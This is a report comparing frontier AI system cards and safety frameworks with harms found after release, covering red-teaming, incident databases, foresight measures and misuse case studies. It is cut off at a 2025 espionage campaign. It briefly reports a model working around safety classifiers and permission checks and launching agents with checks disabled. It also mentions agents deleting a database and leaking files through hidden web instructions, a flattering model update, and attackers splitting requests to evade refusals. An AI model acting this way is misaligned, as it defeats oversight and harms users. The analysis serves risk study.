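# Foreseen and unforeseen harms in the risk assessments of frontier AI models

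## What developers publish before release, and how later harms become known

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It can write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, operate other software by itself. The companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. They publish the results in a system card, a document that also describes the model's risks and safeguards. After release, newspapers report on people who came to harm, volunteers collect the stories in public databases, victims sue, and the company itself finds customers using the model for fraud or hacking. One can judge how well developers foresee the harms of their own models by comparing the system cards with this later evidence.

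The system card is related to the model card, an older and much shorter document that developers attach to models of every size, including those they share on Hugging Face, a public website for AI models. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ran to 244 pages, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary published the day the model was released. Companies that publish system cards usually also have a safety framework, which sets out in advance how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

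### One release, from the first tests to the decision

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public, with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and went to people and organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains how the company reached this decision.

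Anthropic started testing Mythos 5.1 before training had finished, using snapshots of the model. These included a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will look less capable than it is. Some of the tests were automated. On two long virology tasks, which ask the model to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 threshold Anthropic had set for notable capability. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

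The next step was red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, which suggests that the ratings depend on who gives them. An outside firm, Frontier Design Group, also ran an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists.

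Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first choice of areas to test, since they have seen early results and know what abilities to expect. They then recruit outside testers to suit those areas. They prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and gave more attention to disinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The company chooses which version of the model the testers get, writes their instructions, and asks them to log each finding with its category and level of risk. It turns some findings into automated tests for later models.

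The developer's expectations shape the search for harms, although outsiders can widen it. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers working on GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Open-ended instructions make such discoveries more likely, but a few testers working for a few weeks will never cover everything that hundreds of millions of users do.

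Outside organisations also check some of the developer's conclusions. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, looked at whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Anthropic gave it ten business days of access to the model, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran three tasks of its own and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It noted in a footnote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's assessment provides a second opinion, but it relies mainly on information from Anthropic.

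Anthropic wrote the card and ran most of the evaluations in-house. It used outside testers' findings in its risk determinations and launch decision, and the card quotes METR's at length. The threshold findings are written as "we" ("we judge", "we conclude"), and no named official signs them. A card's text can also change after publication. One day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model and corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research.

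Anthropic concluded that the model was safe enough to release to everyone with the filters on, and to vetted users with some of them relaxed. It kept this two-level arrangement for the next version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, among that version's outside testers. Governments sometimes influence access too. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities.

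### Which risks can hold a model back

The September card covers far more risks than Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which deals only with catastrophic ones. The table lists the four threat models from the RSP first, then the card's other risk areas.

| Risk area | Threshold | Finding for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining and using such a weapon | Treated as crossed, as a precaution |
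| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Able to stand in for the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Below the threshold |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance on the model, wide access to sensitive assets, and at least a moderate ability to act on its own and hide it | Applicable; risk "low" |
| Automated research, including AI research | For AI research: able to replace all Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of progress | Below the threshold |
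| Covert influence campaigns | A "Tier 2" line for harmful manipulation | Score within the Tier 2 range; Anthropic calls the test inconclusive |
| Cyberattacks | None among the four RSP threat models | Strongest overall cyber abilities of any Anthropic release up to then |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias, elections | None in the RSP | Mixed compared with Mythos 5 |
| Malicious use of agents; hidden instructions that hijack them | None in the RSP | Refusals about as frequent as in recent models; best result yet on one hijacking benchmark |
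| Dishonesty and factual error | None in the RSP | Less honest under pressure than recent models |
| The model's own welfare | None in the RSP | Much like earlier models |

A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but in principle only with protections in place. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, a bounty for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model.

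Whether a model has crossed a threshold is largely a matter of judgement. Anthropic's finding on CB-2 rests on weaknesses that red-teamers saw: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and guesses presented as facts. The crop-disease exercise is partial evidence against that finding, since Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. On AI research, recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's older tests, so it did not run them again. It relied mostly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of the pace of research, many of which it redacts from its public reports.

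Developers can also change their thresholds. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that Anthropic had narrowed its CB-2 threshold from significant help for people trying to make novel weapons to the replacement of scarce experts, which is strictly harder to reach. In his review of the card for the following version, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he agreed that the new model was below CB-2 but disputed the finding on automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, and Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling. The estimate was for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers close in ability, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it does show that some models have come close to a threshold.

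For risks without an RSP threshold, a bad result can lead to a fix without delaying the release. With the previous pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on the company's own website, and went ahead with the release. Three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model, tested without its production safeguards, refused malicious agent requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, and Anthropic released it too.

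Cybersecurity doesn't fit the division neatly. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and offered it only to partners for defensive work. According to hugobowne's notes on the card, it did so because of the model's hacking ability, not because the RSP required it. A framework therefore shows which risks a developer has promised to act on, but the developer can also hold back a model over other risks.

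### How harms come to light afterwards

After release, evidence of harm comes from many sources, most of which have only partial information about an event. In this field, an incident usually means a reported event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) begins with examples from the press: a $25.6 million fraud, help with planning attacks with explosives, and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Journalists are good at finding such harms because they happen on a particular day and there is a victim or a police file. Reporters have no such starting point for a slow harm spread thinly over many users, such as a slightly worse answer to a common medical question.

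Incident databases gather such cases in one place. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). Members of the public submit alleged incidents, and editors filter and publish them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that crawls the web for media reports and classifies them. These databases make cases much easier to search and compare, but those that draw on the press also miss cases it doesn't cover. Wei and Heim add that most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society, with little participation from industry or government, and that entries often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents.

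Nobody knows what fraction of AI harms gets reported, and as of July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an incident on which to base an estimate. In American aviation, by contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's reporting systems. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remained limited even for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, which have many documented cases. A rise in reported incidents may therefore reflect more harm or only more reporting.

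Courts and regulators can compel disclosure. A lawsuit may bring out chat logs, internal emails and test results that the company never published. But someone who was injured, or their family, must have a lawyer and a plausible account of how the model contributed. The case can last for years, and a settlement may end it before the documents become public. Regulators depend on what the law requires companies to report. Wei and Heim's survey found that, as of mid-2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China's rules require companies to open a channel for user complaints and to report illegal content, while the EU's rules cover "serious incidents". California has since turned its own proposal into law. As other industries know well, the threat of a fine makes a company answerable for harm but also discourages people from volunteering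 what went wrong.

Developers can see what people type into their models better than anyone else can. Several companies publish threat reports on accounts they caught using a model for crime, espionage or propaganda. Bengio and colleagues cite such company analyses as evidence that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Outsiders could hardly have gathered this evidence themselves, and they can't check it. A threat report includes only the cases that the company detected and chose to publish. The company usually loses track of offenders who move to another company's model or carry out the rest of the scheme offline.

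Usage monitoring is broader than threat reporting, since it also picks up bad behaviour that no user asked for. It is the only channel that routinely produces a rate, which is far more informative than a list of anecdotes. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with those checks switched off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. But monitoring detects only what it was designed to detect, and it doesn't cover what happens after the conversation, so a company can see that its model gave someone bad advice without ever learning whether they followed it.

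Problems that come to light later sometimes change what developers write in their next risk assessments. In its September card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developer and user intended, from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A fuller comparison of published assessments with the harms that later came to light has to establish what share of those harms developers had foreseen, counting a passing mention in a card as weaker foresight than a test. It also has to establish whether that share is rising, and whether harms get fixed because they are severe or because they are in the news.

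## What it means for a harm to have been foreseen

Whether a developer foresaw a harm depends on how strictly we define "foresaw". Suppose a system card lists "fraud" among a model's risks, and a year later a gang uses the model to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings. The developer had identified the general risk, but perhaps nobody there had thought about pensioners, checked whether the model would write such messages, or tried to stop it.

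### Five levels of foresight

Foresight can be divided into five levels, from the easiest to reach to the hardest. At each level, the developer must have done the work before the harm occurred.

1. Named: the developer listed a category of risk that includes the harm.
2. Described: it explained how the harm would come about and who would suffer.
3. Tested for: it ran a test that could have revealed the problem.
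4. Given a predicted frequency: it estimated how often the harm would occur, as a number or range that later evidence could contradict.
5. Acted on: it changed the model, the safeguards or the terms of release because of the risk.

The order resembles the one in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to list the large-scale risks a model could pose, write scenarios for them, run evaluations, estimate each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must add safeguards and assess the model again.

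An invented example shows how much the choice of level matters. Ten harms come to light in the year after a company releases a model. The last column gives the highest level each harm reached, under the strict rule that a harm reaches a level only if it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Harm after release | What the company had done beforehand | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms' purchasing agents bid against each other and empty the market of a medical part | Nothing | 0 |
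| A patient takes a wrong dose on the model's advice | Listed "inaccurate answers" | 1 |
| A man has the model write threats to his former partner | Listed "harassment" | 1 |
| A user drops her friends for the chatbot | Listed "overreliance" | 1 |
| A gang defrauds pensioners | Described such scams, ranked them below other risks, ran no test | 2 |
| A hiring tool built on the model marks down women | Described the problem, left testing to customers | 2 |
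| An agent deletes a firm's database | Tested agents in a simulated firm and saw no deletions | 3 |
| The model encourages a suicidal user | Found failures in tests, added a filter, made no estimate of how often it would fail | 3 |
| A lawyer files a court ruling that the model made up | Tested, predicted one invented ruling per 200 legal answers, released the model unchanged | 4 |
| Hidden instructions on a web page make an agent leak files | Tested, added a filter, predicted that one attack in 1,000 would still succeed | 5 |

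The company named nine of the ten harms, described six, tested for four, predicted the frequency of two and acted on one of those two. Depending on the definition of "foreseen", it could correctly claim to have foreseen 90% of the harms, or a critic could correctly put the figure at 10%. The strictest definition is a little unfair to the company because it excludes a filter for suicidal users that the company installed without a forecast. Counting all the harms the company acted on, with or without a forecast, raises the 10% to 20%.

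The ten harms also call for different remedies. Nobody had thought of the harm involving the purchasing agents, so the company might have benefited from more imaginative testers or from people who know how firms buy medical parts. Somebody did think of the harm to the pensioners, but the company decided that other work mattered more. In a similar case, OpenAI released an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 after discussing the risk but not testing for it. The deleted database calls for better tests, because the company looked for the problem and missed it. The company knew roughly how often errors like the invented court ruling would happen and accepted them, perhaps reasonably if most lawyers check their citations.

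Outsiders often can't tell from a system card whether a company discussed a risk and set it aside or never thought of it, because the card omits the risk in both cases. To find out, they would need the company's internal lists of risks and the minutes of the meetings where it set priorities.

### Recall, precision and vague warnings

Two measures from statistics are useful for judging a list of risks. Recall is the share of harms that the list named, and precision is the share of named risks that occurred:

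recall = harms that occurred and were on the list ÷ all harms that occurred

precision = listed risks that occurred ÷ all listed risks

The invented company's recall is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. Suppose its list had 20 entries. The nine harms fall under eight of them, because the wrong dose and the made-up ruling are both "inaccurate answers". Its precision is therefore 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. A company can usually raise its recall by adding entries, but its precision will fall if most of the additions never happen.

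A vague warning avoids this trade-off, but it doesn't help a reader tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If the company had written only that "the model makes mistakes and people may misuse it", it could claim to have foreseen all ten harms, including the purchasing agents. Both parts of the sentence came true, so its precision would also be 100%. But the sentence is true of every language model, so a reader would be just as likely to see it whether or not the model had a particular flaw. Someone who put the chance of leaked files at 2% before reading the warning should still put it at 2% afterwards.

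*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. These filings serve a different purpose from system cards, and the sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but vague warnings create the same scoring problem. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as advance disclosure of Bing Chat making things up in long conversations.

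To find out how common such matches were, Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models reread 94 incidents whose type of risk the company had disclosed beforehand. One model judged that in 46 cases the company had described the harm for the same kind of system or use, in 43 it had described the harm only in general terms, and in five the disclosure didn't match. Tesla accounted for 26 of the 46 specific warnings, since its filings describe crashes with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. Only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents had a specific warning. Model cards have a related weakness. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the risk sections it collected from Hugging Face were copies of one another.

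The filings study used a standard list of 24 types of risk, and 22 of them occurred among its incidents. A company that copied out all 24 headings without examining any of its products would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of 92% across the whole set of incidents. High scores at the first level therefore mean very little unless we also know how specific the list was.

Low precision is hard to interpret too, because a risk that has not yet occurred isn't a false alarm. If a forecaster lists 20 independent risks that each have a 1% chance of occurring in any year, each has a 0.99⁵, or about 95%, chance of not occurring within five years. On average, only one of the 20 will have occurred by then, so even a perfectly accurate forecaster would have a precision of about 5%. Showing that the forecaster was wrong would require the predicted frequencies, which is a good reason to treat a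 numerical forecast as a higher level of foresight than a description.

The harm may also have happened without anyone reporting it. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) points out that finding no matching incident in a database doesn't show that there is no risk.

### Judging a warning after the event

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) asked people to judge how likely various outcomes had been. He told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred, and they gave it a higher probability whether or not this was true. This information also changed which facts they thought relevant, and they were largely unaware of its influence. In another experiment, telling people to ignore what they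 knew did not remove the effect.

Hindsight bias also affects memory. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, 2016) describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's trip to China and later tried to recall their predictions. Some who had thought it unlikely that Nixon would meet Mao remembered thinking it likely.

Hindsight bias can work for or against a developer. The developer's staff may look back at a vague sentence about "overreliance" and sincerely believe that they predicted a user's isolation. A critic may pick one worrying test result out of a 244-page system card and conclude that the company must have known. Fischhoff writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that a book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his research. The book described how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals that had been hard to distinguish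 from noise before the attack.

One protection is to accept as evidence only documents published before the harm, and to ignore people's later recollections. This requires knowing when the harm began, which may be well before a database records the incident. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap was 117 days. If they had used the recording date throughout, they would have counted another 106 incidents as disclosed in advance, although the companies made those disclosures after the harm had started.

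Another protection is to hide from scorers which harms occurred. They could check a system card against a mixture of real harms and similarly plausible invented ones. If they found that the card covered the invented harms as often as the real ones, its apparent success would be due to vagueness.

### Matching incidents to risks

Even an unbiased judge has to decide whether a particular incident is an example of a particular risk. The result depends heavily on how broad the categories are, as Allmendinger and colleagues' counts for the same 1,901 incidents show.

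| What counts as a match | Disclosed before the incident | Disclosed only afterwards | Disclosed neither before nor in the next filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of risk (24 types) | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Same broad domain (7 domains) | 53% | 5% | 42% |
| Any AI harm at all | 71% | 3% | 26% |

The share of harms counted as undisclosed depends on how broad the categories are, even when the companies' foresight is the same. With seven domains, a company that had warned of inaccurate chatbot answers would get credit for foreseeing damage to the public's supply of news and information. Social harms of that kind went undisclosed in 98% of cases with 24 types, but in only 58% with seven domains. Very narrow categories give companies too little credit, because no company can predict the victim, the date and the exact wording of a conversation. A fair comparison should probably give results for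 at least two widths of category, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice.

Many incidents fit more than one category. A fake video of a politician recommending an investment is both fraud and misinformation. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) allowed up to two harms per incident, so its category totals add up to more than the number of incidents. If a developer had named only one of an incident's two harms, someone would have to decide whether to count the incident as foreseen, unforeseen or half foreseen.

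People who classify harms don't always agree. In a small trial for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of its authors labelled five incidents and disagreed most about the type of harm, partly because two of them knew less about the subject. Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort a public collection of AI risks into seven broad categories. Its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time, and many of the mismatches involved risks that could reasonably fit either of two categories. An error rate of this size could easily hide a change of a few percentage points in the share of harms foreseen.

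Matching incidents by model or company name avoids the need for categories, but Kornilova and colleagues call it the least reliable method. A popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, while the most instructive precedent for a new product may involve a different company's model. They describe a method that compares intended uses instead. A language model writes a short statement of what each system was for, and software looks for statements with similar meanings. Someone building a coding assistant would then find an incident in which another coding assistant copied unlicensed code. Reports of failures seldom explain a system's purpose, so the method relies on the language model to infer it correctly.

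In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether categories can cover every incident without overlapping and still be narrow enough to be informative. They also ask how to reconcile categories devised for future risks with records of past incidents.

### Harms that never happened

When safeguards prevent a harm, there is no incident to count. Suppose the invented company had also taken four other risks through all five levels, and its safeguards had stopped every case. The record would still contain ten harms, and the company would still score 10% at the highest level. Including the four prevented harms would raise that score to 5 out of 14, or 36%, but would raise its first-level score only from 90% to 93%. Counting only actual harms therefore lowers developers' scores most at the highest level, where they have done the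 most, because it includes their safeguards only when those safeguards failed.

A company doesn't deserve credit for every disaster that didn't occur, since some would never have happened anyway. Better evidence comes from near misses, in which harm was close but something stopped it. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The AI Incident Database does accept them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The database's editors keep a separate class of "issues" for harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

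Laws differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm it leads to, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's law also covers some events without a victim, including a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raise the risk of catastrophe. Records kept under the two definitions would lead to different conclusions about how well prevention works.

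A fall in the rate of harm per use can also be evidence of prevention. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the number of incidents in a database as a lower bound on harm and compares it with how widely people use the systems. In its case study of chatbots and self-harm, the estimated number of harmful incidents rose between two periods, but use rose much faster, so harm per use fell. Better safeguards could explain such a fall, but so could an influx of less vulnerable users. Comparing similar users with and without the safeguards would help separate the two explanations.

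### First occurrences and repeats

The first known case of a kind of harm tests whether a developer could imagine something that had not happened before. Once newspapers have reported it, any developer can add that kind of harm to its list of risks, so later cases mainly test whether the developer learned from the first.

If one counts both kinds together, the repeats can dominate. Suppose 90 more lawyers file rulings made up by the invented company's model. The company has now named 99 of 100 harms, so its recall rises from 90% to 99%. The share with a predicted frequency rises from 20% to 92%, and the share it acted on falls from 10% to 1%. But the company has thought of no new kinds of harm, and it still hasn't foreseen the purchasing agents.

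Repeats are common because one model serves so many people. Paeth and colleagues observe that when an application has millions of monthly users, even a small probability of invented answers can affect thousands of people. The term proposed for such cases in their database is "variants", meaning incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already recorded. Grouping variants keeps the list manageable but hides how many people were hurt, so a study of foresight needs to count distinct kinds of harm and total cases separately.

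It isn't always clear what should count as one case. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues note that one could record this as a single event or as a separate incident for each family, and that its beginning and end are unclear. Whether an accident is the first of its kind also depends on whose experience is considered. It may be new to one developer but familiar to its competitors, in which case the developer can hardly claim that nobody could have known.

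### What a developer ought to have foreseen

Courts have long dealt with a similar question. In negligence cases, they usually ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen that kind of harm. The five levels record what a developer did foresee, whereas this test concerns what it should have foreseen, so a company can't pass it by leaving an obvious danger off its list.

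The EU's AI Act also uses an objective standard. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but can reasonably be expected, given how people behave and what other software, including other AI, the system may interact with. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that providers have to anticipate such misuse and apply safeguards that reflect the state of the art. Safeguards that were adequate when a company released one model may therefore be inadequate for the next.

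The definition works best for a product with a narrow purpose. The provider states that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so one can ask how people are likely to depart from it. It is much harder to separate use from misuse for a model that will discuss almost anything. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act uses another term, "systemic risk", which includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That wording doesn't depend on the model's purpose, but it still depends on what counts as "reasonably" foreseeable. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, lists "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among the core concepts that the Act either doesn't define or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers.

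A lawyer might well judge the invented company differently from someone who scored its risk list. Fraud against pensioners was plainly foreseeable, so the company would have to defend its decision to rank it low. Even the purchasing agents, which nobody at the company had thought of, could cause it legal trouble, because the Act's definition of misuse expressly includes interaction with other AI systems. Each publicly reported harm also makes it harder to claim that the next one was unforeseeable. Companies that sign the European Commission's Code have to consider serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, when they list a model's risks.

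## Misuse: the uses developers feared and the uses they found

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model for a harmful purpose. OpenAI was publishing lists of possible misuses by 2019, and several developers now report real cases they catch. Comparing the lists with the cases suggests that developers have usually named the right kinds of misuse but have been much worse at judging which would be common.

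### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a given passage for a page or more. Because it feared misuse, OpenAI released only a much smaller version, 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. OpenAI added that there might be others it couldn't yet anticipate.

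In May, OpenAI adopted a "staged release". It published larger versions one at a time, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out, and shared the biggest ones early with selected researchers. One of these groups, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen some discussion of spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or real cases.

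This doesn't show that the fears were wrong. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, since OpenAI estimated that the model wrote reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar topics. OpenAI also couldn't see what people did with the model after downloading it, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes how OpenAI monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware (harmful software) and computer fraud. Talk of misuse had risen after GPT-2 came out, but it followed media coverage of language models, and OpenAI found no successful deployments. It concluded that the threat from low- and mid-skilled users wasn't immediate, although more reliable models could change that. State-backed hackers rarely discuss their work in public, so OpenAI asked professional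 analysts about them, and the analysts had noticed no difference either. The forums were a sensible place to look for the kinds of misuse they covered, but were unlikely to reveal much about others.

### What OpenAI found among GPT-3's users

OpenAI could see far more of how people used its models after June 2020, when it began offering GPT-3 through an API, which lets other companies build products on a model running on OpenAI's computers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what OpenAI learned.

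OpenAI designed its usage rules and abuse-detection systems around the risks it expected. The main examples were misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that writes computer code. OpenAI paid particular attention to influence operations, covert campaigns to sway public opinion. By March 2022, it had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

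OpenAI wrote that it hadn't anticipated some of these uses, and that it had anticipated others but hadn't expected them to be so common. It didn't say which were which. Medical spam seems to belong in the second group, because spam was on the 2019 list and came up again that November. The role-play is harder to classify, because the nearest item on the 2019 list is abusive content for social media, and someone acting out a racist fantasy with a chatbot may have no audience.

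One plausible reason OpenAI prepared mainly for propaganda, even though it had thought of spam, is that tests before release can't show how many people will attempt each kind of misuse. If a model complies with 5% of requests for political propaganda and 5% of requests for medical spam, the two risks look equal in testing. But if spammers then send 100 times as many requests as propagandists, the model will produce 100 times as much spam. Demand for spam was probably larger and steadier because people can make money from it, but OpenAI published no counts for either use, so outsiders can't tell how far off its expectations were.

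A footnote to the review describes a risk that OpenAI foresaw while probably misunderstanding how the harm would come about. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI reasoned that a model could do this work for them, so it limited the length of GPT-3's outputs. It later ran a pilot study with longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to believe that short pieces of text that amplify misleading content, or get more people to engage with it, could be the greater risk. The pilot is weak evidence about propagandists, because it involved a small number of customers and the footnote gives no figures.

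OpenAI also found that existing academic benchmarks often didn't reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Some measured only one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, and others put everything under "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although real users ask a model to write. The benchmarks also left out kinds of output, such as erotic content, that OpenAI had found to be correlated with misuse. OpenAI built its own classifiers to cover what the benchmarks missed. It admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse on which it had no clear policy.

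### GPT-4's risks and the later threat reports

A year after the review, in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card* covers 12 areas of risk, including influence operations, weapons, cybersecurity and harmful content such as advice on planning attacks. Fraud isn't one of the 12, although the card mentions text that could be used to exploit individuals and discusses phishing under cybersecurity.

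More than 50 outside experts helped with the assessment. OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen people with particular educational and professional backgrounds, mostly with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this selection had probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Someone who had worked in a bank's fraud department or interviewed victims of romance scams might have looked for different risks first.

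Scams feature heavily in OpenAI's later threat reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist directed them to a messaging app, where human operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "tasks". ChatGPT also produced daily reports estimating how much more money the network could extract from each victim. A second group posed as law firms that recovered money for scam victims, and used ChatGPT to make a fake bar association membership card.

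OpenAI thinks the dating scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this estimate mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which it couldn't verify. It had already reported another romance scam a year earlier. Judging by the GPT-4 card, OpenAI deserves some credit for anticipating the persuasive messages, but less for anticipating the translation, bookkeeping and staff management that helped the gang run as a business. A test that asks a model to write something plainly harmful would miss most of that work.

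GPT-4's testers had gone much further with influence operations, finding that the model could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. The 2026 report confirms that people misuse models this way but casts doubt on how much the model's writing ability matters. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting them probably mattered more. In one case, accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write batches of short comments for other accounts to post, which is close to what OpenAI had come to worry about in its 2022 footnote.

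In 2023, experts found that GPT-4 could draft realistic phishing emails and explain some software flaws, but was poor at writing the code to exploit them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive abilities. Hackers mostly used ChatGPT to speed up what they already did. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so one Russian-speaking group asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere.

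### The espionage campaign of 2025

A month later, Anthropic published a very different account. In mid-September 2025, the company had noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write and run software. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

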